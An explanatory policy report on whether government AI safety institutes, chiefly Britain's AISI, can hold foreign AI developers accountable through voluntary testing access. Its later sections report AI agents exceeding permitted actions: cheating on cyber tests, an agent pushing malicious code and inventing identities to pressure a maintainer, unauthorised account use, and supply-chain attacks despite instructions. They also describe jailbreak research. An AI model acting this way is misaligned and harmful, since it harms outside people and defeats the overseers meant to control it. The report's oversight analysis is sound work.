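# Can government AI safety institutes hold foreign technology companies accountable without binding powers?

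## What safety institutes are, and what holding a company accountable means

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and advises on their risks, usually without power to license, ban or fine. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea, India, Australia and the European Union have since created similar bodies or given the role to an existing one. The institutes focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Few companies can develop these models, and most of those companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are based in the United States.

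A British or Australian institute that wants to test a frontier model before release usually has to ask a foreign company for access. If the institute finds a dangerous flaw, it also has to ask the company for a fix. Whether this arrangement can hold a company accountable depends partly on what "accountable" means and partly on how far a state's law applies beyond its borders.

### From Bletchley to Seoul

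AI safety institutes follow a British model. In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced a taskforce on AI models with £100 million to spend, and in November, at an international summit at Bletchley Park, it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (AISI). In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, ministers promised to stop developers from "marking their own homework". *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding document, argued that developers tested their own models to no common standard and that nobody outside could verify the results. It added that some tests needed very sensitive national security knowledge that only governments hold.

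Ministers gave AISI three jobs: testing models, researching their risks, and passing findings between governments, companies and researchers. A test, or "evaluation", gives a model a series of tasks to find out what it can do and how it behaves. AISI's early testing list covered help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and harms to society such as manipulation. It also covered the strength of a model's safeguards, and abilities that might let a model escape human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself.

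Ministers said that AISI "is not a regulator", that it would not declare any model safe, and that it would take no responsibility for decisions to release one. techUK (2024), the trade association of the British technology industry, described the tests as early warnings of harm. AISI would keep its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the results, and publish only selected findings, leaving out proprietary and security-related material.

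In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) compared the British, American and Japanese institutes and found that each was a technical body inside government with no regulatory powers. They argued that staying out of regulation kept the institutes small and quick and spared them political fights. The focus on technical work may also have helped with hiring. The American institute recruited Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human feedback, and the British institute recruited Geoffrey Irving, another well-known safety researcher.

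Ten countries and the European Union took up the idea at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. According to the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), their leaders shared an "ambition to develop an international network". The steps toward it "may include" sharing information about models, "as appropriate", wording that does not oblige companies or institutes to share anything. Variengien and Martinet (2024), in *AI Safety Institutes*, expected information sharing to be difficult because test results are often commercially sensitive and can bear on national security, and because the institutes work under different legal mandates.

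Several of the institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names. Britain renamed AISI the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and, in October 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Funding varies widely and does not depend on where the industry is based. The US centre receives about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's annual budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). In October 2026 the British government promised AISI a further £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The European AI Office began with €46.5 million, according to *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison of the institutes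 by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Some of the other figures are several years old or come from plans.

| Jurisdiction | Place in government and legal status | Latest budget or staff | Major developer based there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AISI, in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet; no regulatory powers | About $80 million a year, plus £120 million promised in October 2026 | Google DeepMind, which belongs to the American company Alphabet |
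| United States | CAISSI, in the Commerce Department; no regulatory powers | About $10 million a year | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI |
| European Union | AI Office, in the European Commission; a regulator | €46.5 million at set-up | Mistral (France) |
| Japan | Inside a public agency for information technology; no regulatory powers | About 23 staff | None at the frontier |
| South Korea | Inside a public research institute; no regulatory powers | 10 to 20 billion won a year and at least 30 staff (2024 plan) | None at the frontier, though Naver and LG train large models |
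| Singapore | At Nanyang Technological University; no regulatory powers | S$10 million a year | None |
| Canada | In the federal innovation department; no regulatory powers | C$50 million over five years | Cohere, smaller than the American leaders |
| Australia | In the federal industry department; no regulatory powers | A$29.9 million over four years | None |
| India | A network of universities and other partners under a government programme; no regulatory powers | Possibly 200 million rupees to start | None at the frontier |

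The EU's AI Office is the exception, because it can demand information from developers and fine them under the AI Act. The Centre for Future Generations argued that the office was not really a safety institute, and warned that a body that enforces the law may find it harder to win companies' trust.

### What accountability requires

In a 2007 article, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This is narrower than everyday usage, in which the word often means little more than good conduct. A minister before parliament is the textbook example, because she has to explain her actions, members can question her, and she can lose her job.

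Here the actor is a developer and the forum is an institute, or the government behind it. Accountability can fail at any stage. A company that publishes a long safety document but takes no questions has been transparent but has not been held accountable. An institute that questions a company closely and judges it harshly has only given advice, unless its judgment can have consequences.

An institute without the power to fine may still be able to hold a company accountable. Bovens wrote that the actor *may* face consequences, and he counted informal ones, such as damage to a reputation. A body other than the forum can impose them. Audit offices and ombudsmen can rarely punish anyone, but they report to a parliament or a minister who can, which Bovens called "diagonal" accountability. An institute could work the same way if its government were willing to act on its findings and the companies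 believed that it would.

In November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham had AISI publish a letter warning him that AI capabilities might outrun people's ability to control them. AISI wrote that current safety techniques "have significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Two days earlier, Burnham had spoken to Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind. He pressed both men on what their own research was showing, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He also asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent tests. There was therefore a forum that asked questions and made its worries public, but it imposed no obligation, because Burnham made only requests and offers.

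### Information and remedies

A state can have the power to obtain information from an AI company without having the power to order a remedy, though debates about AI regulation tend to conflate the two. The first power lets the state make a company produce documents, answer questions or open a model to testing. The second lets it order the company to repair a safeguard, delay a release, withdraw a product or pay a fine.

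Most safety institutes can neither compel developers to submit models for testing nor ban dangerous models. They depend on voluntary access, which a developer can narrow or withdraw without breaking any law. A law that only required developers to submit their models for testing would not let an institute stop the release of a model with a serious flaw. A regulator that could ban dangerous models but not require testing would have to take the developer's word on which ones were dangerous.

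Access also varies in degree. With "black-box" access, testers send a model questions and read its answers, much as a customer does. With "white-box" access, they can examine its internal workings. Variengien and Martinet also distinguished between access before and after "tuning", the later training that shapes how a model responds. Tuning can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests without removing the knowledge behind them. Testers who see only the tuned version learn how well the refusals hold up, but may learn much less about what the model could do for somebody who got past them. A company can therefore truthfully announce that a government tested its model, even if the company's choice of access determined much of what the government could find.

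When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, anyone can download and test it without permission. The AI Security Institute has tested Chinese models this way, and found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Getting information about such models is fairly easy, but remedying any problems found is close to hopeless because the developer cannot recall the copies.

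### Reaching a company abroad

Legal authority over a foreign company comes in two steps, and the first is much easier than the second.

A state may regulate any company that serves its market, wherever the company has its head office. The EU's AI Act, for example, covers developers that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether or not they are established in the EU. International law does not stop Britain, Australia or Canada from legislating in the same way.

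In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice left states wide freedom to make rules about conduct abroad but held that a state may not exercise its power on another's territory without permission. British inspectors therefore have no power to enter a data centre in Texas unless the United States agrees. In practice, a state can enforce its rules only against the company assets, staff and local subsidiaries within its reach, or by restricting the company's access to customers.

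Governments have almost no leverage over some foreign companies. In September 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, €30.5 million. Clearview replied that it had no place of business or customers in the EU and called the decision unenforceable. The leading AI developers are more exposed because OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in London and paying customers across Europe, and much of Google DeepMind's staff works in Britain.

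Even so, the strongest sanction, shutting a developer out of the market, also hurts the state that uses it, because its own businesses and public services lose the model. A developer can also use this against the state by threatening to leave. Pre-release testing is difficult to enforce because the developer has not yet sold the model in the country, so a foreign government has no product to seize or suspend. Its best option is to make testing a condition of sale. A country with a large market can probably enforce that condition, but one with a small market risks getting the model late or not at all.

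The company's home government may also object. When the US Commerce Department renamed its AI safety institute in June 2025, it tasked the institute with guarding American technology against burdensome regulation by foreign governments. A state that acts against an American developer may therefore end up in a dispute with the US government.

### Leverage without law

Leverage is anything that makes a company worse off if it refuses or fails to act, and it need not come from a statute. Institutes and their governments have five plausible sources of leverage.

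The first is expertise. Some developers told the Centre for Future Generations that they chose to work with AISI because it did the best work. This evidence is anecdotal and flattering to AISI, but the mechanism is believable, because a company about to release a model to millions of people would rather hear about a weakness in its safeguards from a government tester than from an attacker. However, a company that declines to work with AISI loses only the advice, and it loses less as its own staff or private testers get better.

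Classified government knowledge is harder to replace. Without access to the relevant details, a developer's staff may be unable to judge how close a model's answers come to a working weapon. The UK government gave this reason for holding that only governments could run some of the tests. An American developer, however, could turn to the US government for such knowledge instead of the UK's.

Publicity puts pressure on a company through customers, investors and legislators. But when access is voluntary, a company embarrassed by an institute may not let it test the next model. The institute then has a reason to soften its findings or keep them private, even if nobody asks it to.

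Governments also buy AI, and a ministry could refuse to buy from a developer that declined testing. How much pressure this puts on the developer depends on the buyer, because American federal contracts can matter to a developer's business in a way that Australian or Canadian ones probably cannot.

Finally, the threat of later legislation can put pressure on companies. Araujo and colleagues thought that being part of government had probably helped the institutes negotiate access, because companies that refused risked stronger enforcement later. Britain's Labour Party made the threat explicit in 2024, when it promised binding rules for the developers of the most advanced models. The Centre for Future Generations noted that legislation might damage AISI's relations with companies, or might stop them from backing out of their voluntary commitments. The threat has to be credible, and it becomes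 less so if a government keeps postponing its law.

Supporters and critics of the voluntary model can agree that companies cooperate when they have little to lose. They disagree about what happens when an institute's request would delay a valuable release or expose a failure. The useful evidence comes from cases where the company had something to lose, and four questions help identify it.

1. Did the institute get the model? Timing and depth count here. A few days with a finished product is a different thing from weeks with an early version.
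2. Could it publish what it found? If the company or the government can keep a finding private, publicity gives the institute no leverage.
3. Did the company change anything because of it? "Because" is the hard part. Developers repair faults for many reasons, and the company and the institute both gain from crediting the repair to their partnership.
4. Did refusal or inaction cost the company anything? The cost could be a fine, a lost contract, a delayed launch or a bad week in the press. A company that pays no such price when it says no has been cooperating by choice, and it can choose differently with its next model.

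## How Britain's institute gets access to models by agreement

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI depends on developers' goodwill. That goodwill has secured a fair amount of access. By December 2025, AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). It is much harder to find out on what terms AISI got those models, how many it received before release, and which other models it never saw.

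### How a test runs

The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) is the fullest public description of the procedure. It covers testing in general but does not give the terms for any named model, and AISI called parts of it a work in progress.

AISI first selects which systems to test. It looks for those likely to match or beat the best existing models, using the computing power that went into training as a rough guide to how capable a model will be. An outside body can't easily know what a company is about to release, so the company presumably has to tell AISI that a model is coming as well as agree to the test.

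AISI does much of the work before the model arrives. Staff write down the method, the scoring and the kind of headline result they expect, and reviewers approve the experiments and a draft report. Scientists call this preregistration and use it to avoid adjusting a study to fit its results. It also saves AISI time once the model arrives, which matters because the company may be about to launch it.

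The company then gives the testers access to the model. AISI asks for both the version that customers will get and a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse requests. It also wants to switch the surrounding safeguards on and off, and to fine-tune the model, or train it further on chosen tasks. With this access, it can test the model's abilities and its defences separately. AISI also asks for regular meetings with the company's own testers, a description of the planned safeguards, and the results of the company's internal tests.

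Not every company has supplied everything on AISI's list of what good testing needs, but some have supplied a lot. Whittaker's note for the law firm Burges Salmon, *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic worked on their safeguards with AISI and the US centre in 2025, and that AISI credited developers with giving it deep access to their systems.

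Testing proceeds in tiers, and a worrying result in one tier triggers the next.

| Tier | What the testers do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Light | Automated questions and tasks, which another AI model marks against experts' criteria | A few days, or one to two weeks with checks and reporting |
| 2. Standard | Custom attempts to draw out the model's abilities, new attacks on its safeguards, some probing by experts | One to two weeks |
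| 3. Elevated | Full expert probing, sometimes with trials that compare people who use the model against people who use ordinary tools such as internet search | Several weeks |

A model that triggered all three tiers in turn would need more than a month of testing. AISI called the tiers its "ideal end state" and admitted that it struggled to test rigorously to tight timelines. It was considering doing most of the testing on a "proxy", an earlier version similar enough to the final one, because the company could supply it sooner.

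AISI did not say in this account how many days it had with any model. Across the industry, outside reviewers' access before release has ranged from none to more than 20 working days. A cyber exercise in July 2026 gives some idea of how fast AISI can work. AISI completed 122 test runs in four days, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. The exercise tested agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

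AISI and the companies both keep secrets during a test. AISI limits each project to a named list of staff and uses code names, one for each main company and another for each pre-release test. Its staff have signed strict non-disclosure agreements, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column from September 2026. AISI in turn wants companies to guarantee that they will not log its tests. A company that kept the testers' questions could train its next model to pass them, and some questions may draw on sensitive government knowledge.

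Finally, AISI reports its results to the company, ideally before launch, and the company decides whether to release the model. AISI does not explain in its account of testing whether a company can veto publication or cut a passage.

When AISI published its first results in May 2024, it called the five models red, purple, green, blue and yellow, according to Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024). It withheld their names even though all five were already publicly available. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* later counted only two detailed evaluations of named models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against 22 models that AISI had tested anonymously. AISI's December 2025 trends report also pooled its results, techUK noted.

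AISI was quicker and more open about Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 but did not release to the public because it was so good at finding security flaws. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) reports that the institute published its findings six days after the announcement. AISI can evidently name a company's model and publish fast, but in this case it confirmed what Anthropic had already said publicly about the model's dangers. A finding that contradicted a company days before a big launch would better test AISI's freedom to publish.

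### The first promises

Just before the Bletchley summit in 2023, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic promised to give AISI access to their latest models before release, according to *Safety first?* (2024), a critique by the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research body. AISI's early work was based on this promise.

Half a year later, the arrangement looked unreliable. The Ada Lovelace Institute cited press reports that three of the four major developers had failed to give AISI the access it had requested to their newest models. It did not say which three, or whether they had refused outright or were still negotiating terms.

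The AI Security Institute (AISI) gave a more positive account in the same month. It wrote that it had tested one frontier model before release and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies since Bletchley. It did not give a number of refusals or name any companies that were slow to cooperate. Both accounts can be true, because one completed test and some friendly conversations are about what one would expect if most of the companies were holding back.

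Access then improved. Anthropic let AISI test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before launching it in June 2024. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) quotes a post in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark confirmed this. By October, AISI claimed "several" pre-deployment tests.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-documented failure of access involves Google. On 25 March 2025 the company made Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguably the most capable model then available, free for anyone to use, and published nothing about its safety testing. About a week later, Google's head of product for Gemini said there was no model card because the release was "experimental". A model card is the document in which a developer reports on a model's tests and limits. PauseAI, a campaign group, published a timeline of these events.

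Google told Fortune (2025) in April that it had tested the model internally before release, but did not answer direct questions about whether AISI had taken part. It published a short model card 22 days after the launch and a longer one on 28 April that mentioned outside testers without naming them.

The government did little. In July, in reply to a parliamentary question, the minister Feryal Clark said she expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements", according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025). She added that AISI was in continuing discussions with all major developers. At the end of August, PauseAI published an open letter signed by, among others, the digital rights campaigner Baroness Kidron and the former defence secretary Des Browne. Google DeepMind confirmed only after this letter that it had not shared the model with AISI until after the release.

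Whether Google broke its word depends on which promise is meant. The letter relied on Google's commitments from the Seoul summit in May 2024. As PauseAI (2025) quoted them, Google promised to test models "before deploying" them, with independent evaluators where appropriate, and to disclose "how, if at all," governments were involved. PauseAI argued that calling a model experimental made no difference once the public could use it. This seems right, because commitments bind a company very little if it can avoid them by choosing a label. Google also did badly on disclosure, taking nearly five months to answer a simple question about AISI.

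The Seoul promise about testing is weaker than the letter implied. The words "as appropriate" let Google decide when it needed outside evaluators, and nothing in the quoted text gave AISI in particular a right to access the model. Google's conduct is much harder to reconcile with the 2023 promise, which, if the Ada Lovelace Institute described it correctly, was to give AISI the latest models before release.

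Google received some bad press over the episode, most of it after the model's public release. The episode did not end its relationship with the AI Security Institute, which now advertises an expanded research agreement with Google DeepMind.

Other companies also decided for themselves how much they had to do when releasing a model. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying the model was "not a frontier model", and that AI safety researchers criticised Meta's brief model card for Llama 4. These were failures to publish rather than to give AISI access, but both kinds of failure happened because the developer decided when its promise applied.

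### What Britain could see by August 2026

In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. Nobody can check this claim properly without a list of the models and the dates AISI received them. "Access" might include models that AISI received after launch, as it did Gemini 2.5 Pro, and "Western" leaves out the Chinese developers.

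Good evidence supports part of the claim. The Star reported that AISI was the only government body outside America to get Mythos for testing. AISI had also reached agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to a piece from the Center for European Policy Analysis. The piece's author held a fellowship that bears Google's name.

In September Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, made a more modest claim than the minister. He told a parliamentary committee that AISI could test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. By then AISI did not have access to a new Anthropic model, Mythos 5.1, which no organisation outside the United States had received, as de Zoete acknowledged in the letter quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new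 AI models*.

The public record differs a lot between developers.

| Developer | Evidence of access up to August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and tested Mythos while Anthropic was withholding it from the public |
| OpenAI | AISI tested GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra before release |
| Google DeepMind | Agreement in place; AISI received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after release |
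| Microsoft | Agreement in place |
| Meta | One press report of testing before wider release |
| xAI | None in the published lists of partners |
| Chinese developers | AISI tested models whose weights anyone could download |

The evidence of an agreement is least clear for Meta. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* listed Meta among the companies whose models AISI tests before wider deployment. But the Ada Lovelace Institute did not list it among the companies that made the 2023 promise, and CEPA did not list it among those with agreements in 2026. Meta has published the weights of its Llama models, so AISI could have tested those without an agreement.

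xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is missing from all of these lists. It may still have cooperated, since AISI keeps much of its testing confidential, but a minister who wanted to show that Britain had "almost every" Western model would need to say something about xAI. As for the Chinese companies, AISI's tests of their published weights are no sign of cooperation.

### What the study of the White House promises measured

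Wider evidence on whether AI companies keep voluntary promises comes from America. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises. Seven companies made them in July 2023, eight more in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. The promises included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights from theft.

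The researchers broke the promises down into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the promises' own wording, which gave 480 scores across the companies. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Press reports and leaks did not count. The researchers used an AI search tool to find extra documents but read and judged the sources themselves.

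The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The top six were all large companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, and each scored at least 60%. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero in these figures can mean that a company did nothing, or that it did the work and published no evidence, so the figures don't show how often companies kept their word. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that companies may have good security reasons for silence and may sometimes lack the authority to reveal what they told a government.

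The study can show even less about access to models. Two of the indicators, testing by outsiders and sharing information with governments, are related to access, but a company could satisfy both without giving any government institute a model before release. It could also give an institute full access under a confidentiality agreement, publish nothing about it, and score zero on both. The companies also made their promises to the White House, and AISI had no part in them.

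The study does show clearly how little anyone could verify about the companies' promises. The White House created no mechanism for monitoring them or telling the public what became of them. It also changed their scope between the first two rounds, from models more powerful than any then released, in July 2023, to models more powerful than the company's own best, in September. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as compliance, and suggest that companies report on their progress after six months. Britain's arrangement with the developers has the same gap, since an outsider can't calculate AISI's success rate without knowing how many models it asked for.

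### Why developers agree

Developers get something useful from the AI Security Institute (AISI). It has more than 100 technical staff, many of them from AI safety organisations, universities and the leading AI companies, and taxpayers fund its work. AISI says that developers keep working with it because its tests are "rigorous, reproducible and grounded in real-world risk". It has an interest in saying so, but companies have described the benefit in similar terms. According to Jackson, Clark said that Anthropic's work with the American institute strengthened the company's "ability to identify and mitigate risks".

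Hiring from the industry has probably made companies more willing to share their models. CEPA reports that AISI recruited staff from Google DeepMind and other leading developers, and that this helped build trust. Sharing an unreleased model is risky for a company because a leak could expose its design choices or even the weights. The company may feel safer with testers who have handled such secrets before.

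A government test also gives a company credibility. Customers have reason to doubt a developer's claim that its new model is safe enough to release, and an independent tester with no commercial stake can make that claim easier to believe. Companies may also hope to influence the rules. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, welcomed the American institute in 2024 partly because he hoped their collaboration would offer "a framework that the rest of the world can build on". That suggests an interest in common standards. OpenAI and Anthropic have since complained that the British and American institutes test models differently, according to Raconteur.

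Classified government knowledge is a further attraction, as CEPA notes, though an American company can get much of it at home.

It is harder to tell how much companies cooperate in the hope of avoiding legislation, since they have an obvious reason not to advertise that motive. Narayan said in August 2026 that Britain would consider binding rules if the voluntary arrangements stopped protecting the public, so a company that wanted to keep those arrangements had a reason to make them look successful. Companies also made their White House promises with legislation in prospect, undertaking to follow them until regulation on the same issues came into force. But by September 2026, Mint noted, the heads of AI companies were publicly asking for more government intervention. Some may now fear an unregulated race more than regulation, or may just prefer rules they have helped to write.

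### Who sets the terms of a test

The Ada Lovelace Institute argued in 2024 that voluntary terms limit the number of tests and also weaken them. Its researchers spoke to dozens of people who worked on AI evaluations or on safety in other industries. They found that testers usually had only black-box access and could not examine the developer's training data. Without that data, testers have trouble knowing what dangerous abilities to look for.

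They also warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which a company could let AISI test one version of a model and then change it before release. Even small changes can affect a model's behaviour unpredictably. AISI's idea of testing earlier proxy models would increase this risk, and AISI said that nobody yet knew how to define "sufficiently similar".

Many of the evaluators interviewed said existing tests suited companies better than they suited regulators or the public. Commercial incentives led companies to focus on performance and on problems that might damage their reputation. This criticism applies more to the companies' internal testing than to AISI's. AISI said it chose which risks to test for by the scale of the possible harm, and there is little sign that companies dictated its choices.

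Companies have a lot of control over how deep the tests go. AISI does not appear to have publicly answered the Ada Lovelace Institute directly, but its October 2024 account seems to agree in part. AISI called for helpful-only models, control over safeguards, fine-tuning and enough time, and said it had learned the value of each from experience. This suggests that not every developer was already providing all of them. But AISI did not adopt the Ada Lovelace Institute's conclusion that testing means little without the power to block a release. It argued that tests were still useful because they let developers fix weak safeguards and gave the government warning of new risks.

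Two years later the disagreement had narrowed. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute praised AISI's "world-class technical capacity" but said it still relied on voluntary cooperation and had no connection to regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). In November *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, also listed the lack of statutory powers over model access as a gap.

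### The four questions

1. Did the institute get the model? Often, from OpenAI and Anthropic, and sometimes late from Google. There is little or no public evidence of early access from Meta, xAI or the Chinese developers.
2. Could it publish what it found? In part. AISI has published results for a few named models and anonymous or pooled results for most, and the public does not know whether companies can veto a report.
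3. Did the company change anything because of it? In some cases, including faults in GPT-5 that OpenAI fixed before release.
4. Did refusal or inaction cost the company anything? Very little. Google got some bad press and a mild reminder from a minister.

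## What companies did when the British institute found faults

AISI defends voluntary testing partly by arguing that developers use its findings to fix weak safeguards. Enough is public about three sets of findings to check this claim. They come from repeated attempts to break through models' safeguards, a cyber exercise in July 2026 that got out of control, and a test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that September.

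### Safeguards that take longer to break

A jailbreak is a way to get a model to answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse. A universal jailbreak works on many such requests, so an attacker doesn't need a new one for each question. AISI's red team, the staff who play the attacker, look for universal jailbreaks and record how long the search takes.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covered models released between 2022 and October 2025. Over that period, the red team broke every system it tried, but finding a jailbreak began to take much longer. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, put the increase at roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. *State of Jailbreaks*, by AISI's Xander Davies (2025), gave similar figures, with the time for some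 models rising from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months.

The results behind the average also varied widely. Davies said that on one model, a jailbreak for a narrow set of biological requests took about five hours, while one for other harmful requests took about ten minutes. Models with published weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

Davies found that models' general ability explained less than a tenth of the variation in their resistance to jailbreaks. He credited developers' effort and investment, for example in classifiers, which are separate programs that monitor conversations and flag harmful exchanges. So safeguards improved because companies decided to spend money on them, and AISI's findings may have influenced those decisions.

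In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), OpenAI said its work with the American and British institutes had led to "real-world security improvements", including stronger safeguards against biological misuse. It described quick exchanges in which the testers reported weaknesses and its engineers fixed them. This is good evidence that OpenAI used the advice, though it is the company's own account.

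The 40-fold figure doesn't isolate AISI's contribution. It compares different models, and nobody knows how the later ones would have fared without AISI's reports. Developers also had their own red teams and knew their models could be jailbroken. OpenAI's internal rules call for stronger safeguards on models it rates as highly capable in biology, so it had its own reason to invest in those safeguards. AISI probably contributed specific attacks that OpenAI's staff had missed.

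AISI tests successive models, so someone outside the company checks whether the defences have improved. But AISI is checking the results of its own advice. The hours of human effort needed to break the defences may also be a poor guide to future attacks. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

AISI was free to report that faults remained, and it did so for every system it had tested. It also said that protection varied between companies, but it pooled its results, so customers could not tell which company's model was easiest to break. The pooling also prevents readers from matching a particular repair to a particular warning and the date the developer received it. None of these accounts mentions a developer delaying or limiting a release because of a jailbreak.

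### The 122 test runs

On 21 July 2026, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A few days later, it started a routine exercise in which the agents went much further.

The exercise compared two "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that an agent has to break into. Seven models made 122 attempts. AISI gave the agents open internet access, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, agents in 10 of the attempts took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some of them aimed at real people and organisations.

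Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. Mythos 5 made 43 of the attempts and went out of bounds in about one run in five. AISI traced most of the actions to a single sustained effort by one agent, which tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused to accept it. Sol's two actions, both in one run, involved outside accounts and services that the agent had no permission to use. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

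AISI had made some of this possible. It had not told the agents how they could use the internet, and nobody monitored the runs live. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies". AISI accepted part of the blame but pointed out that some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly.

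AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July and stopped the exercise within about an hour. They told OpenAI on 3 August, according to the company's response (OpenAI, 2026). AISI and OpenAI both published accounts the next day.

OpenAI promised to review its approach to outside testing "in the coming weeks". The review would cover how the company assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, what monitoring it expects, and how quickly testers should report incidents. OpenAI announced no change to GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's response is less well documented. AISI said it was still investigating with both companies, but did not report that either had changed its model. Neither AISI nor OpenAI mentioned a delay or new limits on a release.

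The most definite changes were AISI's own. It promised tighter network controls, live monitoring, and checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. It also planned an independent review by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. OpenAI's review could narrow AISI's access, because the company planned to reconsider internet access and lowered safeguards, among other things. That may be sensible after what happened in July.

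Both developers already knew that their agents could get into outside systems during evaluations. In July, OpenAI agents had broken out of one of the company's internal evaluations and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic had disclosed that its Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during its own evaluations. AISI's new evidence concerned deception. According to Scientific American, AISI described the Mythos episode in its technical report as the clearest case it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions.

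AISI could clearly publish in this case. It named both models one day after telling OpenAI, and in October it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. The case would have been hard to keep secret anyway, because AISI had to notify both the users the agent had contacted and GitHub, which hosted the software project.

### What OpenAI knew when it released GPT-6 Astra

AISI based a new test on the recent attacks on real software projects, and ran it on GPT-6 Astra before the model's release. The test was designed to measure how often Astra would carry out a "supply-chain attack", which means tampering with outside software that the target relies on. AISI gave Astra a very hard simulated hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other AI models generated the responses to Astra's actions, so it could not reach any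 real system.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on the model, included AISI's first results. Astra carried out such attacks in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. Astra often asked for permission first, but sometimes went ahead after only an automated reply. OpenAI had these results by 3 September, when it published the card and released the model.

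AISI published its own account on 28 September, based on tests with the cyber classifiers again switched off. Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra's rate is more than double the 12% implied by the card. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when the card appeared, so the two figures may come from different versions of the test.

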